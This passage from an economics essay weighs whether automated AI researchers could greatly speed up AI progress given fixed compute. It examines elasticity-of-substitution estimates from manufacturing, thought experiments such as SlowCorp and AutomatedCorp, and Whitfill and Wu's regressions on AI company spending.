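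A defender of low ceilings can answer that imprecise estimates of σ are not necessarily too low. Most of the errors that Oberfield and Raval examine would push estimates up toward 1. For example, if a company pays similar wages at all its plants, the plants respond little to local wages, and an economist would mistake this for a σ close to 1. The corrections in the meta-analysis also lower the estimate. Imprecision is therefore a reason to consider a wider range of ceilings, but not to raise the middle of that range.

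### New production methods

Davidson's next objection does favor a higher σ. Most studies, he writes, measure what happens soon after the mix of inputs changes, and studies of longer periods tend to find higher values. Cobb-Douglas also describes long-run growth well. He cites a 2003 hypothesis by the growth economist Charles Jones to explain the difference. A firm that suddenly gets many more workers can't use them well at first, because its existing methods need a certain amount of equipment per worker. Over time, people invent methods that suit the new mix.

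A hypothetical laboratory with one unit of compute shows how this could remove the ceiling. Its present method needs one unit of compute and one unit of labor per unit of research, so extra labor is useless. A second method, with smaller test runs and much more careful analysis, needs half a unit of compute and 10 units of labor per unit of research. With 20 units of labor, the laboratory can switch to this method and double its research. If a third method needs a quarter of a unit of compute and 100 units of labor per unit of research, 400 units of labor allow four times the original research.

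Each method is Leontief, with a σ of zero. But if the sequence continues, every 20-fold increase in labor doubles research effort, which is a Cobb-Douglas relationship with an exponent of about 0.23 on labor. If the methods run out, research effort has a ceiling again, which is 4 if the third method is the last. Oberfield and Raval mention a related result from 1955 by the economist Hendrik Houthakker, who showed that an economy of Leontief producers can behave as a whole like a Cobb-Douglas function. Other distributions of productivity among the producers give other values of σ.

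Factories may take decades to redesign production, but Davidson suggests that fast-thinking AI systems could reorganize AI research in days or weeks. The short-run bottleneck might then never be visible. He adds that AI can improve through several routes, such as better experiments, better data or better software around a model, and that a laboratory would focus on whichever depends least on compute.

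The factory data partly address this. Differences in local wages last a long time, with a correlation of 0.93 between 1990 and 2000, so the plants had years to adjust, yet their σ was only 0.3 to 0.5. Oberfield and Raval also followed individual plants over time and found a σ of 0.21 in the short run and 0.34 in the long run, which is higher but still far below 1.

Those comparisons can't capture inventions that become available to every plant in the country, which are central to Jones's hypothesis. Oberfield and Raval model such inventions separately. They find that if σ is below 1 with existing technology, its long-run value lies between that value and 1. New methods would then raise the ceiling, perhaps by a lot, but might not remove it.

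The success of Cobb-Douglas in describing long-run growth is also weaker evidence than it seems. Even when capital and labor are complements, their shares of income can stay constant if technology makes workers more productive and wages rise at the same rate. And in American manufacturing the shares have not stayed constant, with labor's falling from about 0.73 in 1970 to 0.55 in 2011.

Faster thinking may not be enough to redesign AI research, because a lab has to try a new research method to find out whether it works. If trying it means training models, the redesign itself requires scarce compute. Jones's hypothesis is a good reason to take values of ρ close to zero seriously, as Davidson does. It would justify setting ρ to zero only if AI researchers could keep finding methods that use less and less compute.

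### Extrapolation beyond the data

Davidson put the variation in the mix of inputs at about twofold in practice. In Raval's data for a typical industry in 1987, the ratio of capital costs to labor costs was 2.1 times as high at the 75th-percentile plant as at the 25th, and 5.7 times as high at the 90th as at the 10th. These are ratios of costs rather than quantities, and Raval attributes persistent gaps between plants largely to technology, so only part of the variation reflects substitution in response to wages.

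Even a precise measurement of σ within that range would not determine the ceiling, because σ could change as labor grew further. Oberfield and Raval's σ describes how the ratio of capital to labor responds to a small change in prices, given the plants that exist at the time. They do not claim that manufacturing as a whole follows a CES function. When they re-estimate everything for each census, σ falls from 0.72 in 1987 to 0.54 in 2007, mainly because customers became less responsive to prices and plants became less able to replace workers. Applied to AI research, a σ of 0.72 gives a ceiling of 5.9, and a σ of 0.54 gives a ceiling of 2.3.

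Low values of σ require less extrapolation than high ones. At σ = 0.7, output reaches half the ceiling with 12 times today's labor, compared with 14,000 times at σ ≈ 0.83 (ρ = −0.2). If the manufacturing figure is right, the formula therefore has to hold only moderately far beyond the data for the gains from extra labor to start falling short. The objection also applies to optimistic forecasts, since nobody has tested Cobb-Douglas, or Davidson's preferred range for ρ of −0.2 to 0, with a thousandfold increase in labor. But a forecast for ten times the labor is much better supported than any figure for unlimited labor.

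### Smarter and faster workers

Davidson also objects that the estimates describe what happens when firms have more workers, whereas AI researchers would become smarter and faster as well as more numerous. He expects compute to limit the gains from speed and intelligence less than the gains from adding researchers, so he raises his estimate of ρ.

The factory studies partly account for skill by measuring labor by what a plant pays its workers, so an engineer who earns three times as much as an assembler counts as three assemblers. Like the CES formula, this assumes that more workers can substitute for more able ones. Someone defending the use of these studies for AI could likewise argue that a researcher who thinks ten times as fast is worth at most ten researchers and still has to wait for test runs.

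That answer works better for speed than for intelligence. Wages reflect differences between human workers who use much the same equipment. They don't measure how much more a researcher with better judgment would learn from each experiment, and learning more per experiment would raise the ceiling without changing ρ. Davidson's point is therefore a good reason to expect faster research than the factory figures imply, but the gain may come from more productive compute rather than easier substitution.

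### Factories and laboratories

Even a perfect estimate of the elasticity for factories might not apply to AI research. Davidson notes that a washing-machine manufacturer has no real equivalent of testing an idea on a smaller model, and would gain much less than an AI laboratory from optimizing every step of its work. Factory estimates could also overstate how much extra labor helps a laboratory, because a factory can hire a night shift to run the same machines for more hours, while a laboratory that already keeps its chips busy around the clock cannot.

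Estimates of σ vary so much among manufacturing industries that their average is only a rough guide to any one of them. This suggests that the average is an even less reliable guide to AI research, which differs far more from those industries. Most of Raval's estimates for broad manufacturing industries fall between 0.15 and 0.75, which would mean ceilings between 1.1 and 8. He also cites an earlier study of American plants in which σ ranged from 0 to 2 across industries and averaged about 1.

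The estimates are weak evidence that compute and labor are complements, because the more careful plant-level studies mostly find a σ below 1. Epoch AI treats a software-only takeoff as unlikely by default, though it concedes that the evidence is low quality and that σ for AI research could be 1 or higher. That default relies too heavily on evidence from factories. A forecaster with no other information could reasonably start with a negative ρ, but should be ready to abandon a ceiling of 5 given modest evidence against it from AI research itself.

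## Thought experiments and the history of research inputs

No AI laboratory has had unlimited labor, but it's easier to imagine how much research would slow down if a laboratory had far less labor than it does now. In 2025, in the discussion of Davidson's post, Ryan Greenblatt used thought experiments of this kind to argue against low ceilings on how much unlimited labor could speed up research.

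### One researcher, one abacus and a company of slow aliens

Greenblatt imagined a world with today's compute and a single AI researcher, Bob, who is as able as a typical employee of an AI company but thinks ten times more slowly. Someone in Bob's world could take ρ = −0.4 from the factory studies and conclude that billions of superintelligent researchers would speed up progress only about fourfold (the formula gives 5.7 with α = 0.5). That conclusion would be absurd, because today's companies already make progress far more than four times as fast as Bob. Greenblatt also imagined today's researchers with no computer except a man with an abacus. By the same reasoning, modern chips could speed up their work only about fourfold.

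Davidson replied that the people in these worlds would be using the wrong value of α. He sets α to 0.5 because both inputs are visibly valuable today. Companies pay top researchers very high salaries, and researchers keep asking for more compute. In Bob's world, companies would pay almost nothing for extra chips, because Bob can't use the ones he has.

The formula supports Davidson here. Suppose today's laboratory has 1,000 researchers, so Bob supplies a ten-thousandth of its labor. If ρ = −0.4 and compute's share is 0.5 today, its share in Bob's world is only 0.02. Bob's research pace is about 1/1,900 of today's, and his ceiling is about 10,600 times his own pace, which is the same speed as 5.7 times today's pace. His ceiling would be 5.7 times his own pace only if compute's share in his world were also 0.5.

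Other participants doubted that salaries show much about the value of labor. One argued that salaries weren't that high, and that companies hire famous researchers partly to impress investors. A participant replied that, at least at Meta, pay had since risen to within a factor of ten of spending on compute.

In Greenblatt's third case, which is harder to dismiss, a company has OpenAI's resources but employs aliens who think a tenth as fast as humans, and the best of them is about as good as OpenAI's median technical employee. Greenblatt guessed that this company might progress a tenth as fast as OpenAI. By symmetry, a company whose employees all thought ten times faster and matched the best researchers should progress at least ten times faster than OpenAI. He would find it surprising if the returns to better labor stopped at exactly the level of today's researchers.

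When labor and compute are complements, however, the CES formula implies that cutting labor by a given factor slows research more than increasing it by the same factor speeds research up. The two effects are equal only under Cobb-Douglas. With α = 0.5, if N times the labor speeds up research by a factor of S, then 1/N of the labor slows it down by a factor of N/S. At ρ = −0.4, for example, 32 times the labor makes a laboratory 3.2 times faster, but 1/32 of the labor makes it ten times slower.

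A large slowdown from cutting labor is poor evidence for a high ceiling on the speedup from adding it. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) suggest that automation could speed up AI progress substantially, because progress would probably slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many researchers, or if they worked a tenth as fast. But at a given compute share, the slowdown is larger when the ceiling is lower. With α = 0.5, a tenfold cut in labor slows research by a factor of 3.2 under Cobb-Douglas and 5.5 at ρ = −1, where the ceiling is only 2. A dramatic slowdown is evidence against a very high compute share, because with α = 0.9 and ρ = −0.2 the same cut would slow research by a factor of only 1.3.

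### Slow corporations

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland turn the alien case into a comparison of three imaginary companies. Each has the same total compute, equal to one Nvidia H100 chip running for 10 million years.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
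| Their quality | median at a leading AI company | a normal mix after rapid hiring | the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

The different periods stand for thinking speed. AutomatedCorp represents a company whose 200,000 AI researchers do 50 years of thinking in one calendar year. Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp achieves. He concludes that AutomatedCorp should be at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp, and his best guess is about 20 times.

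The workforce grows fivefold in one step and 50-fold in the other because larger teams duplicate more work. Greenblatt and Lifland's numbers correspond to a parallelization exponent, applied to headcount alone, of 0.7 for the fivefold step and 0.3 for the 50-fold step. Each step then multiplies effective labor by about 160, ignoring differences in quality. The CES formula with α = 0.5 gives these results.

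| ρ | NormalCorp's speed relative to SlowCorp | AutomatedCorp's speed relative to NormalCorp |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 | 13 |
| −0.1 | 17 | 9.2 |
| −0.2 | 23 | 6.8 |
| −0.4 | 39 | 4.2 |
| −1 | 80 | 2.0 |

Every row is consistent with the guess that SlowCorp is at least ten times slower than NormalCorp. A sceptic can accept that guess and still expect AutomatedCorp to be only four times as fast as NormalCorp, because the tenfold speedup comes from assuming symmetry.

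Greenblatt and Lifland discuss why symmetry might fail. A farmer with the right amount of water for his land would lose most of his wheat with 100 times less, but would gain little from 100 times more. A company that balances its spending on chips and salaries might be in the same position. They doubt that this matters much. The compute used in AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012, which makes it hard to believe that research is balanced only within a narrow range. Companies also can't hire much faster or better people at any price, so today's quality of labor isn't the result of a careful choice.

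A commenter on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* argued that today's research methods don't suit SlowCorp's ratio of 625,000 chips per researcher. If the field had always had so few researchers per chip, it would have automated far more of its testing and made its training runs parallel enough to finish in a day. SlowCorp would still be slower than NormalCorp, but by much less than if it suddenly appeared in today's world. The commenter had no intuition about how fast this better-adapted SlowCorp would be.

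This objection weakens the thought experiment considerably. Our guess about SlowCorp combines the effect of scarce labor with the shock of a sudden change, and only the scarcity has an opposite in AutomatedCorp.

Another commenter worried that 1,000 research groups might find the same 20 insights 50 times, and thought a tenfold speedup was more likely than a twentyfold one. Greenblatt answered that even if output grows with the number of workers raised to a harsh exponent of 0.4, having 50 times as many workers helps about as much as making them five times faster. He added that AutomatedCorp's researchers are also 50 times faster.

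### A 10,000-fold change in the mix of inputs

If research is like the wheat farm, labor and compute have to be near balance today. Greenblatt argues from history that if they are strong complements, they can't have been near balance for most of the past decade. He estimates that compute for AI experiments grew by about eight orders of magnitude in the 13 years after AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that helped start the deep-learning boom. Labor grew by only three or four orders of magnitude, and may have grown by only about two after adjusting for quality and duplicated work.

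On the more cautious figures, compute per unit of labor rose 10,000-fold. If compute's share is 0.5 now, its share s at the start satisfied

s/(1 − s) = (1/10,000)^ρ

At ρ = −0.4, the right side is about 40, so compute's share was about 0.98. The ceiling in 2012 was 0.98^(−2.5), or about 1.06, which means unlimited labor would have sped up AI research by only 6%. The table repeats the calculation for other values of ρ and for a millionfold rise, which corresponds to Greenblatt's lower estimate of labor growth.

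| ρ | Compute's share in 2012 (10,000-fold rise) | Ceiling in 2012 (10,000-fold rise) | Ceiling in 2012 (millionfold rise) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 0.98 | 1.06 | 1.01 |
| −0.2 | 0.86 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| −0.1 | 0.72 | 29 | 9.4 |
| −0.05 | 0.61 | 18,000 | 3,400 |

A ceiling of 1.06 is very hard to believe. Batch normalization, a 2015 method that makes deep networks easier to train, works on networks small enough for 2012 hardware, and unlimited researchers could surely have found it and similar ideas sooner. A ceiling of 2.1 is more plausible, since many later advances may have depended on bigger computers. It still seems low to me for a young field with so many untried ideas that take little compute to test.

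Greenblatt makes the same point about a more recent period. Three or four years before he wrote, laboratories had about 100 times less compute. Suppose ρ is −0.4 and labor didn't grow. If compute's share is 0.5 now, unlimited labor would have sped up research by only 44% back then. If the share was 0.5 back then, it is 0.14 now, and unlimited labor would speed up research by a factor of about 145 today. Greenblatt thinks extra labor would obviously have helped a lot back then. If so, a low ρ implies that extra labor could speed up research a great deal today.

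If laboratories minimized their costs, a ρ of −0.4 also implies that compute's share of research spending fell from 98% in 2012 to 50% now. Greenblatt thinks compute's share clearly did not fall. A proper test needs data on both prices and quantities, which Whitfill and Wu use in their regressions.

Defenders of a low ρ could argue that better tools made each researcher more productive, so effective labor grew faster than headcount. But a tenfold productivity gain would raise the 2012 ceiling at ρ = −0.4 only from 1.06 to 1.17. To keep the inputs in balance, researchers would have had to become 10,000 times as productive. Duplicated work could also narrow the gap, but only if it reduced the value of extra compute more than the value of extra labor.

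Davidson found the historical argument against the simple formula "pretty compelling" and moved further toward values of ρ above −0.2, though he had already considered values between −0.2 and 0 most likely.

Greenblatt himself suggested how the ceiling could still be low. Perhaps more compute always speeds up research, while labor multiplies the pace by a factor that can't rise much further, whatever the amount of compute. Compute could then have grown a hundred-million-fold without labor becoming a bottleneck, and unlimited labor might still give only a tenfold speedup. In this model, extra labor eventually becomes worthless even if compute grows just as fast, which Greenblatt called a bit wild. Davidson found it less strange, because there may be a point past which smaller experiments are uninformative and nobody can design better ones, but he doubted that research would reach that point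 before a tenfold speedup.

### Which input is fixed

The historical argument treats raw compute as the input that complements labor. But compute matters to researchers because it lets them run experiments, and the number of experiments a chip can run depends on their size.

If useful experiments can be run on models of a fixed ability, better algorithms reduce the compute each one needs. Davidson considers this a serious problem for the sceptic, because a laboratory with fixed chips could then increase both of its inputs, labor and experiments. In Whitfill and Wu's notation, the number of experiments is proportional to A × K_res, where K_res is research compute. Once AI systems do nearly all the research, labor is A × K_inf/c. Doubling A then doubles both inputs and therefore research effort, whatever σ is, and the condition for explosive growth becomes φ + λ > 1, the same as when the inputs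 are substitutes. There would still be a limit on how much unlimited labor could speed up research, but it would rise as algorithms improved.

But small experiments may stop being informative. Davidson asked whether researchers could have developed reasoning models, or training from human feedback, through any number of experiments on models the size of GPT-2. Such models may be too weak to show whether the methods work. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, said in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that changes that help small models can hurt large ones, and that researchers never know for certain whether a trend will continue.

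This version also makes a low ρ even less compatible with history, because the number of experiments that need little compute has grown faster than raw compute. If algorithms became 1,000 times as efficient after 2012, the 2012 ceiling for ρ = −0.2 falls from 2.1 to 1.2.

The sceptic can avoid both problems by counting only near-frontier experiments. Whitfill and Wu define their number as

E = x × K_res / K_tra

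where K_tra is the compute used for training and x measures how far researchers can extrapolate from smaller runs. If a test at a thousandth of full size is reliable, x is 1,000. Better algorithms cancel out of the ratio and leave E unchanged.

Davidson guessed that the number of near-frontier experiments a laboratory can run has shrunk slightly over the past decade, because training runs have grown faster than the compute for experiments. He estimated that labor grew perhaps 100-fold over the same period, or tenfold after allowing for duplicated work and declining average quality. On these estimates, the ratio of labor to experiments has changed only about tenfold, and in the opposite direction. With ρ = −0.4 and equal shares today, the share of experiments a decade ago was 0.28 and the ceiling was 23, compared with 5.7 now. This history is believable, and it also explains why companies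 keep spending more on chips, since they need more compute just to keep E constant.

| Scarce input | Growth since 2012 | Effect of better algorithms on the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Raw research compute | about a hundred-million-fold | none |
| Experiments at a fixed level of ability | even more | the ceiling rises in proportion |
| Near-frontier experiments | little or none | none |

Forethought objected that the near-frontier argument implies algorithmic progress should have slowed over the past ten years, which it has not. Training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world can run significantly fewer near-frontier experiments than it could ten years ago. But growth in labor could have made up for this decline. If the number of these experiments fell to a tenth while effective labor rose tenfold, then with ρ = −0.4 and equal shares today, research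 effort would still have risen 2.6-fold, because labor used to be the scarcer input.

Better extrapolation is a more serious challenge to the near-frontier version. If AI researchers could learn from tests at a ten-thousandth of full size what human researchers now learn from tests at a hundredth, x and the ceiling would both rise 100-fold, taking the ceiling from 5.7 to about 570. One commenter guessed that laboratories usually check new training methods at no less than a hundredth of the final scale. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small runs and might get better at it, but that small experiments may reveal little about much larger models. They conclude that more data is needed to settle the question.

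A laboratory could also shrink its largest training runs. Greenblatt suggested that an automated company might cut its training compute by a factor of about 1,000, which he equated with losing a little over four years of algorithmic progress. If the company kept its research compute the same, it could run 1,000 times as many near-frontier experiments, and its ceiling would rise 1,000-fold. At 30 times today's pace, it would make up the lost four years in less than two months. Davidson agreed that this strategy was plausible. It would fail if the new algorithms stopped working at larger scales and the company still needed a large model.

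Greenblatt also questioned why the size of today's largest run should matter. If nothing learned at one scale applied at the next, past algorithmic progress would be useless for future AI, yet companies still use transformers, the network design behind most language models. Someone who thinks the size does matter could reply that past gains accumulate, but that finding new ones requires larger experiments.

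Davidson thought the slow-aliens thought experiment was probably the strongest argument against the near-frontier version. If experiments and labor are strong complements, the aliens should have little use for extra compute, because they can't write code fast enough to use what they have. But they could still let computers search automatically through many network designs, or run every test at full size. Evolution similarly produced intelligence with a great deal of trial and error and almost no thought. Davidson didn't consider the argument devastating, because a sceptic could insist that extra compute would be useless to the aliens.

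The sceptic can take a slightly less extreme position. At ρ = −0.4, if the aliens work at a tenth of our pace, 1% more experiments would raise their research effort by 0.2%. But even unlimited experiments would speed up their work by only about 74%, which still seems too little if automated search works at all.

### Replacing compute or avoiding it

A CES function with a negative ρ assumes that labor can never fully replace the scarce input, however the sceptic defines that input. Greenblatt imagines AI researchers doing a network's arithmetic in their heads, which contradicts the assumption, but only at absurd quantities of labor. He estimated that a man with an abacus performs a tenth of an operation per second and a modern chip performs 10^15. Replacing one chip would take 10^16 such people, and replacing NormalCorp's 10 million chips would take 10^23. Up to roughly that point, a laboratory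 would still behave as if its output had a ceiling.

Labor can replace a test run with much less work by predicting its result. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems are already better than human experts, in some situations, at predicting which research ideas will work. A laboratory that could predict results very well could save its compute for the few ideas whose results it couldn't predict. This would raise its research effort a lot if most test runs are now predictable failures, but much less if the valuable results are the surprising ones.

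Davidson's last argument is that a laboratory may not need compute-heavy experiments at all. In a CES function with complements, the scarcest input limits output. Forethought suggests that AI research might instead advance as fast as its best route allows, because only one of the several routes to better AI has to work. Each route, such as writing better software around an existing model, would have its own ρ.

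An example shows how much this could matter. Suppose 90% of today's progress comes from a route with ρ = −0.4 and 10% from a route with ρ = −0.1. Assume also that compute's share is 0.5 in both routes, that each route keeps its present compute, and that their contributions add.

| Labor | Compute-heavy route alone | Both routes |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000× | 4.9 | 6.1 |
| 1,000,000× | 5.6 | 16 |
| unlimited | 5.7 | 107 |

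The minor route raises the ceiling almost 20-fold, but with 1,000 times the labor it raises the pace by only about a quarter. The benefit would come sooner if the lab also moved compute to the minor route, or if that route already accounted for more of today's progress.

The routes' contributions might not simply add up. Better software around a weak model may soon stop helping until someone trains a stronger one, in which case the routes are themselves complements. A shortage of training compute or data, which Cunningham and colleagues treat as possible limits separate from compute for experiments, could also slow several routes at once. Good ideas could also run out sooner on a route that needs few experiments than on the others.

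## Estimates from the spending of AI companies

Chips became much cheaper between 2014 and 2024, while AI researchers did not. Every AI laboratory therefore had a reason to use more compute per employee, and the size of the increase should show how easily compute replaces labor. Whitfill and Wu used this idea to make the first direct estimate of σ for AI research.

The method assumes that a laboratory minimizes its costs. If r is the price of a unit of compute and w is the wage, the CES function turns this assumption into the condition

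[α/(1 − α)] × (K/L)^(−1/σ) = r/w

Solving for K/L and taking logarithms gives

ln(K/L) = σ ln(w/r) + σ ln[α/(1 − α)]

This equation gives a straight line with slope σ when ln(K/L) is plotted against ln(w/r). Whitfill and Wu let each company have its own constant, so they estimate the slope from changes within each company over time. A company that always uses a lot of compute therefore doesn't distort the slope.

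Whitfill and Wu's data cover DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023. The main regressions have 27 observations, each for one company in one year, although the years listed in the paper add up to only 25. Headcounts come from PitchBook, a financial data company. The price of compute is the rental price of the chips each company was probably using, adjusted for how many calculations those chips perform. Labor includes only human employees, because Whitfill and Wu assume that AI contributed nothing to research before 2025. Leaving out 2024, the year with the most doubtful data, hardly changes their results.

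### One trend, two elasticities

Whitfill and Wu estimate a σ of 2.58 when the input is raw research compute. At that value, compute and labor are easy substitutes, and there is no ceiling on how much unlimited labor can speed up research. They also tried near-frontier experiments as the input, because useful tests may have to grow with the largest models, and got a σ of −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, the ceiling is 1, so unlimited labor does not speed up research at all.

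The near-frontier regression differs from the other only by also controlling for training compute, K_tra. The price of a near-frontier experiment is proportional to r × K_tra, so larger training runs can raise it even if chips get cheaper. Putting this price and the number of experiments into the cost condition gives the same equation as before, plus a term (1 − σ) ln K_tra.

To see how this changes the answer, suppose that over one year a laboratory's wages stay the same, the price of compute falls 30%, its training compute and research compute both grow 4.5-fold, and its staff doubles.

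| | Raw compute | Near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Amount per employee | rises 2.25-fold | halves |
| Price relative to wages | falls 30% | rises 3.15-fold |
| Implied σ | 2.3 | 0.6 |

In both columns, the laboratory's spending on compute rises by 58% relative to its spending on staff, so the wage share falls. If compute got cheaper, the laboratory must have bought so much more of it that spending on it still rose relative to spending on staff, which means it treated the two as substitutes. If experiments got more expensive, the laboratory kept paying for them instead of making do with more staff, which means it treated the two as complements. Whitfill and Wu explain their own results in the same way.

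The choice between the two versions therefore depends on whether useful experiments have to grow with frontier models, which can't be determined from spending data. Whitfill and Wu offer one statistical argument against the raw-compute version. If that version were correct, controlling for training compute should not change the coefficient on relative prices, but the coefficient changed from 2.58 to −0.10.

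That argument would be stronger if they had measured research compute separately. They had no such data for most companies and years, so they set research compute at one third of training compute throughout, based on a report by The Information, a technology news site, about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Training compute is therefore on both sides of the regression, as part of the quantity being explained and as one of the explanatory variables. Any error in the training compute figures also appears on both sides, which makes training compute look more important than it is and leaves less for prices to explain. This overlap also helps explain why the near-frontier version fits suspiciously well, accounting for 98% of the variation.

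Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that assuming research compute is always a third of training compute also fixes the number of near-frontier experiments, so the near-frontier estimate depends entirely on headcounts. A slope of −0.10 means that, at a given level of training compute, companies had about 1% more staff when wages were 10% higher relative to the price of compute.

The cost condition also requires the coefficient on ln K_tra to equal 1 − σ, but the regression doesn't impose this restriction. This is probably why its estimate of σ is so far below the 0.6 in the example, which satisfies the restriction. With the restriction imposed, the estimate might still imply complements, but much weaker ones. With α = 0.5, a σ of 0.6 gives a ceiling of 2.8 instead of 1.

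### How fragile the estimates are

Whitfill and Wu re-estimated both versions in several ways.

| Data or method | Observations | σ, raw compute | σ, near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 27 | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Without 2024 | 23 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 11 | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| 2020 onward | 16 | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Local wages as an instrument | 27 | 2.77 | 0.13 |
| Different compute prices | 27 | 0.89 | −0.13 |

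The results are qualitatively similar in every case in the near-frontier column but not in the raw-compute column, although the paper describes both that way. In the raw-compute column, calculating compute prices differently lowers σ to 0.89, which makes compute and labor complements and, with α = 0.5, gives a ceiling of about 325. The standard error is about 0.12, so the data are consistent with both a ceiling of 10 and no ceiling. The estimate of σ from 2020 onward is also less than one standard error from 1.

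The changed prices are also a problem for the near-frontier version. A raw-compute σ just below 1 means spending on compute grew slightly more slowly than spending on staff. Because experiments became more expensive, the cost condition would then imply a near-frontier σ slightly above 1, far from −0.13.

Even the main near-frontier estimate is compatible with a modest speedup. Its standard error is 0.42 after Whitfill and Wu allow for errors in the data, so a conventional 95% interval extends to a σ of about 0.72. At that value, with α = 0.5, the maximum speedup is a factor of 5.8, similar to the maximum from American manufacturing. Because the data cover only four companies, the true uncertainty is probably larger than any standard error suggests.

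The next table changes one assumption at a time in the made-up year, to show what errors in the data could do.

| Change to the example | σ, raw compute | σ, near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3 | 0.60 |
| Research compute grows 3-fold, not 4.5-fold | 1.1 | 0.96 |
| Research staff grows 1.5-fold, not 2-fold | 3.1 | 0.35 |
| Wages rise 20% | 1.5 | 0.72 |
| Compute price falls 50%, not 30% | 1.2 | 0.85 |
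| Algorithms triple what each chip achieves | 1.3 | 0.60 |

The constant ratio of one third is the most worrying assumption. If research compute was always some other fixed multiple of training compute, the error would affect only the constant, not the slope. A ratio that changed over time would bias both estimates, and in the example, slower growth in research compute makes them almost equal, at about 1. The gap between threefold and 4.5-fold annual growth can't have lasted a decade, because the ratio would have fallen more than 50-fold. But Anthropic is in the sample for only three years and DeepSeek for two, so even a few years of such a gap would matter for them.

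The size of the ratio is also uncertain. Final training runs took about a tenth of OpenAI's development compute in 2024, and Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, report similar proportions for Chinese companies and for OLMo 3, a family of openly released models. At those proportions, experimental compute is about nine times final training compute, rather than a third of it. Much of the difference probably comes from how companies define "training", since they may include large development runs even if no product uses the results.

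Staff numbers have a similar problem, because PitchBook doesn't separate researchers from salespeople and product teams. If a company hired mostly salespeople after releasing a popular product, its research staff grew more slowly than its total headcount. Correcting for this would push the two estimates further apart.

Whitfill and Wu took wage data from company accounts for DeepMind up to 2023 and for OpenAI from 2016 to 2018. They filled in the rest from job postings, salary websites and news reports, using the pay of mid-level researchers and assuming that salary makes up 40% of total pay. If that percentage stayed constant, its size doesn't affect the slope, but it may have changed because companies competing for a few famous researchers often pay them in shares. The estimates for DeepMind alone, where the wage data are best, are close to the main ones, so poor wage data probably don't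 explain why the two versions differ.

Prices also respond to the laboratories' own demand. If researchers discover that larger experiments are unusually informative, laboratories want more chips. Chip prices then rise at the same time as compute per employee, and the regression underestimates σ. Whitfill and Wu worry more about overestimating σ. Better research tools might raise wages by making each researcher more valuable, while also letting each researcher use more compute. The regression would then attribute the extra compute to substitution in response to higher wages.

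They try to solve this problem with an instrument, a variable that affects the mix of inputs only through relative prices. Their instrument is the general level of skilled wages near each company. Using it barely changes the estimates, but I don't find this very reassuring. Local wages rose in the same years that companies scaled up compute for many other reasons, so the instrument may largely reflect a shared trend. It is also only a borderline predictor of relative prices in the near-frontier version, with a test statistic just under 10, the usual minimum.

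The raw-compute version also has a weakness, because it ignores how better algorithms affect experiments. If better algorithms let a chip run three times as many useful tests each year, the true price of a test fell much faster than the rental price. Correcting for this moves the estimate toward 1 but never past it. In the example, the raw-compute σ falls from 2.3 to 1.3.

### Experiments that could measure σ

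In their September 2026 paper, Cunningham and colleagues give no new estimate of σ and call the 2025 findings inconclusive. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Anson Ho and Whitfill had called for laboratories to test the question directly. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and experimental compute. They admit that this is expensive and propose using AI labor instead of human labor to reduce the cost. An even cheaper option is for a laboratory to ask its managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

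An experiment inside one laboratory would give the same σ under both versions of the model, unlike the spending data. All the teams work at the same time and have the same largest AI model, so a team with half the compute can also run half as many near-frontier experiments. The resulting σ is the one that determines the maximum speedup from unlimited labor when compute is fixed.

The survey would reveal compute's share much better than σ. Let A be the factor by which doubling labor raises research effort, and B the factor for doubling compute. The CES function implies

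A^ρ + B^ρ = 1 + 2^ρ

With α = 0.5, however, both answers are 1.41 under Cobb-Douglas and 1.40 at ρ = −0.2, and no manager can tell those apart. (Duplicated work lowers all the answers, but the answer for doubling both inputs shows by how much.)

A useful experiment needs much larger changes in compute, and cutting compute is easier than adding it. A team with a hundredth of its usual compute would keep 10% of its research effort under Cobb-Douglas, 6% at ρ = −0.2 and 2% at ρ = −1. A laboratory could detect differences of that size if it had a good measure of research effort and gave the teams time to adapt their methods.

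### What companies spend on compute and staff

Compute's share, α, hardly affects the ceiling under either of Whitfill and Wu's two main estimates of σ. If σ is 2.58, there is no ceiling for any share, and if σ is zero, the ceiling is 1. The weaknesses of both estimates suggest that the true value might lie between them, in which case the share would matter a great deal.

A laboratory that minimizes its costs spends on each input in proportion to that input's output elasticity, so published accounts give some idea of the elasticity for compute. Epoch AI collected spending data for Anthropic and for two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to publish detailed accounts when they listed their shares in January 2026. MiniMax spent $142 million on research and development compute and $48 million on staff in the first nine months of 2025. Z.ai spent $183 million and $72 million on these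 in the first half of that year. Compute's share of the combined spending on compute and staff was 0.75 at MiniMax and 0.72 at Z.ai.

Epoch AI relied on press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research and development compute in 2025, and $2.9 billion on staff and everything else apart from serving customers. Compute's share was therefore at least 0.59. According to Epoch AI's *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%*, each of the three companies spent more on compute than on everything else combined. That comparison includes the chips that serve customers, which α excludes.

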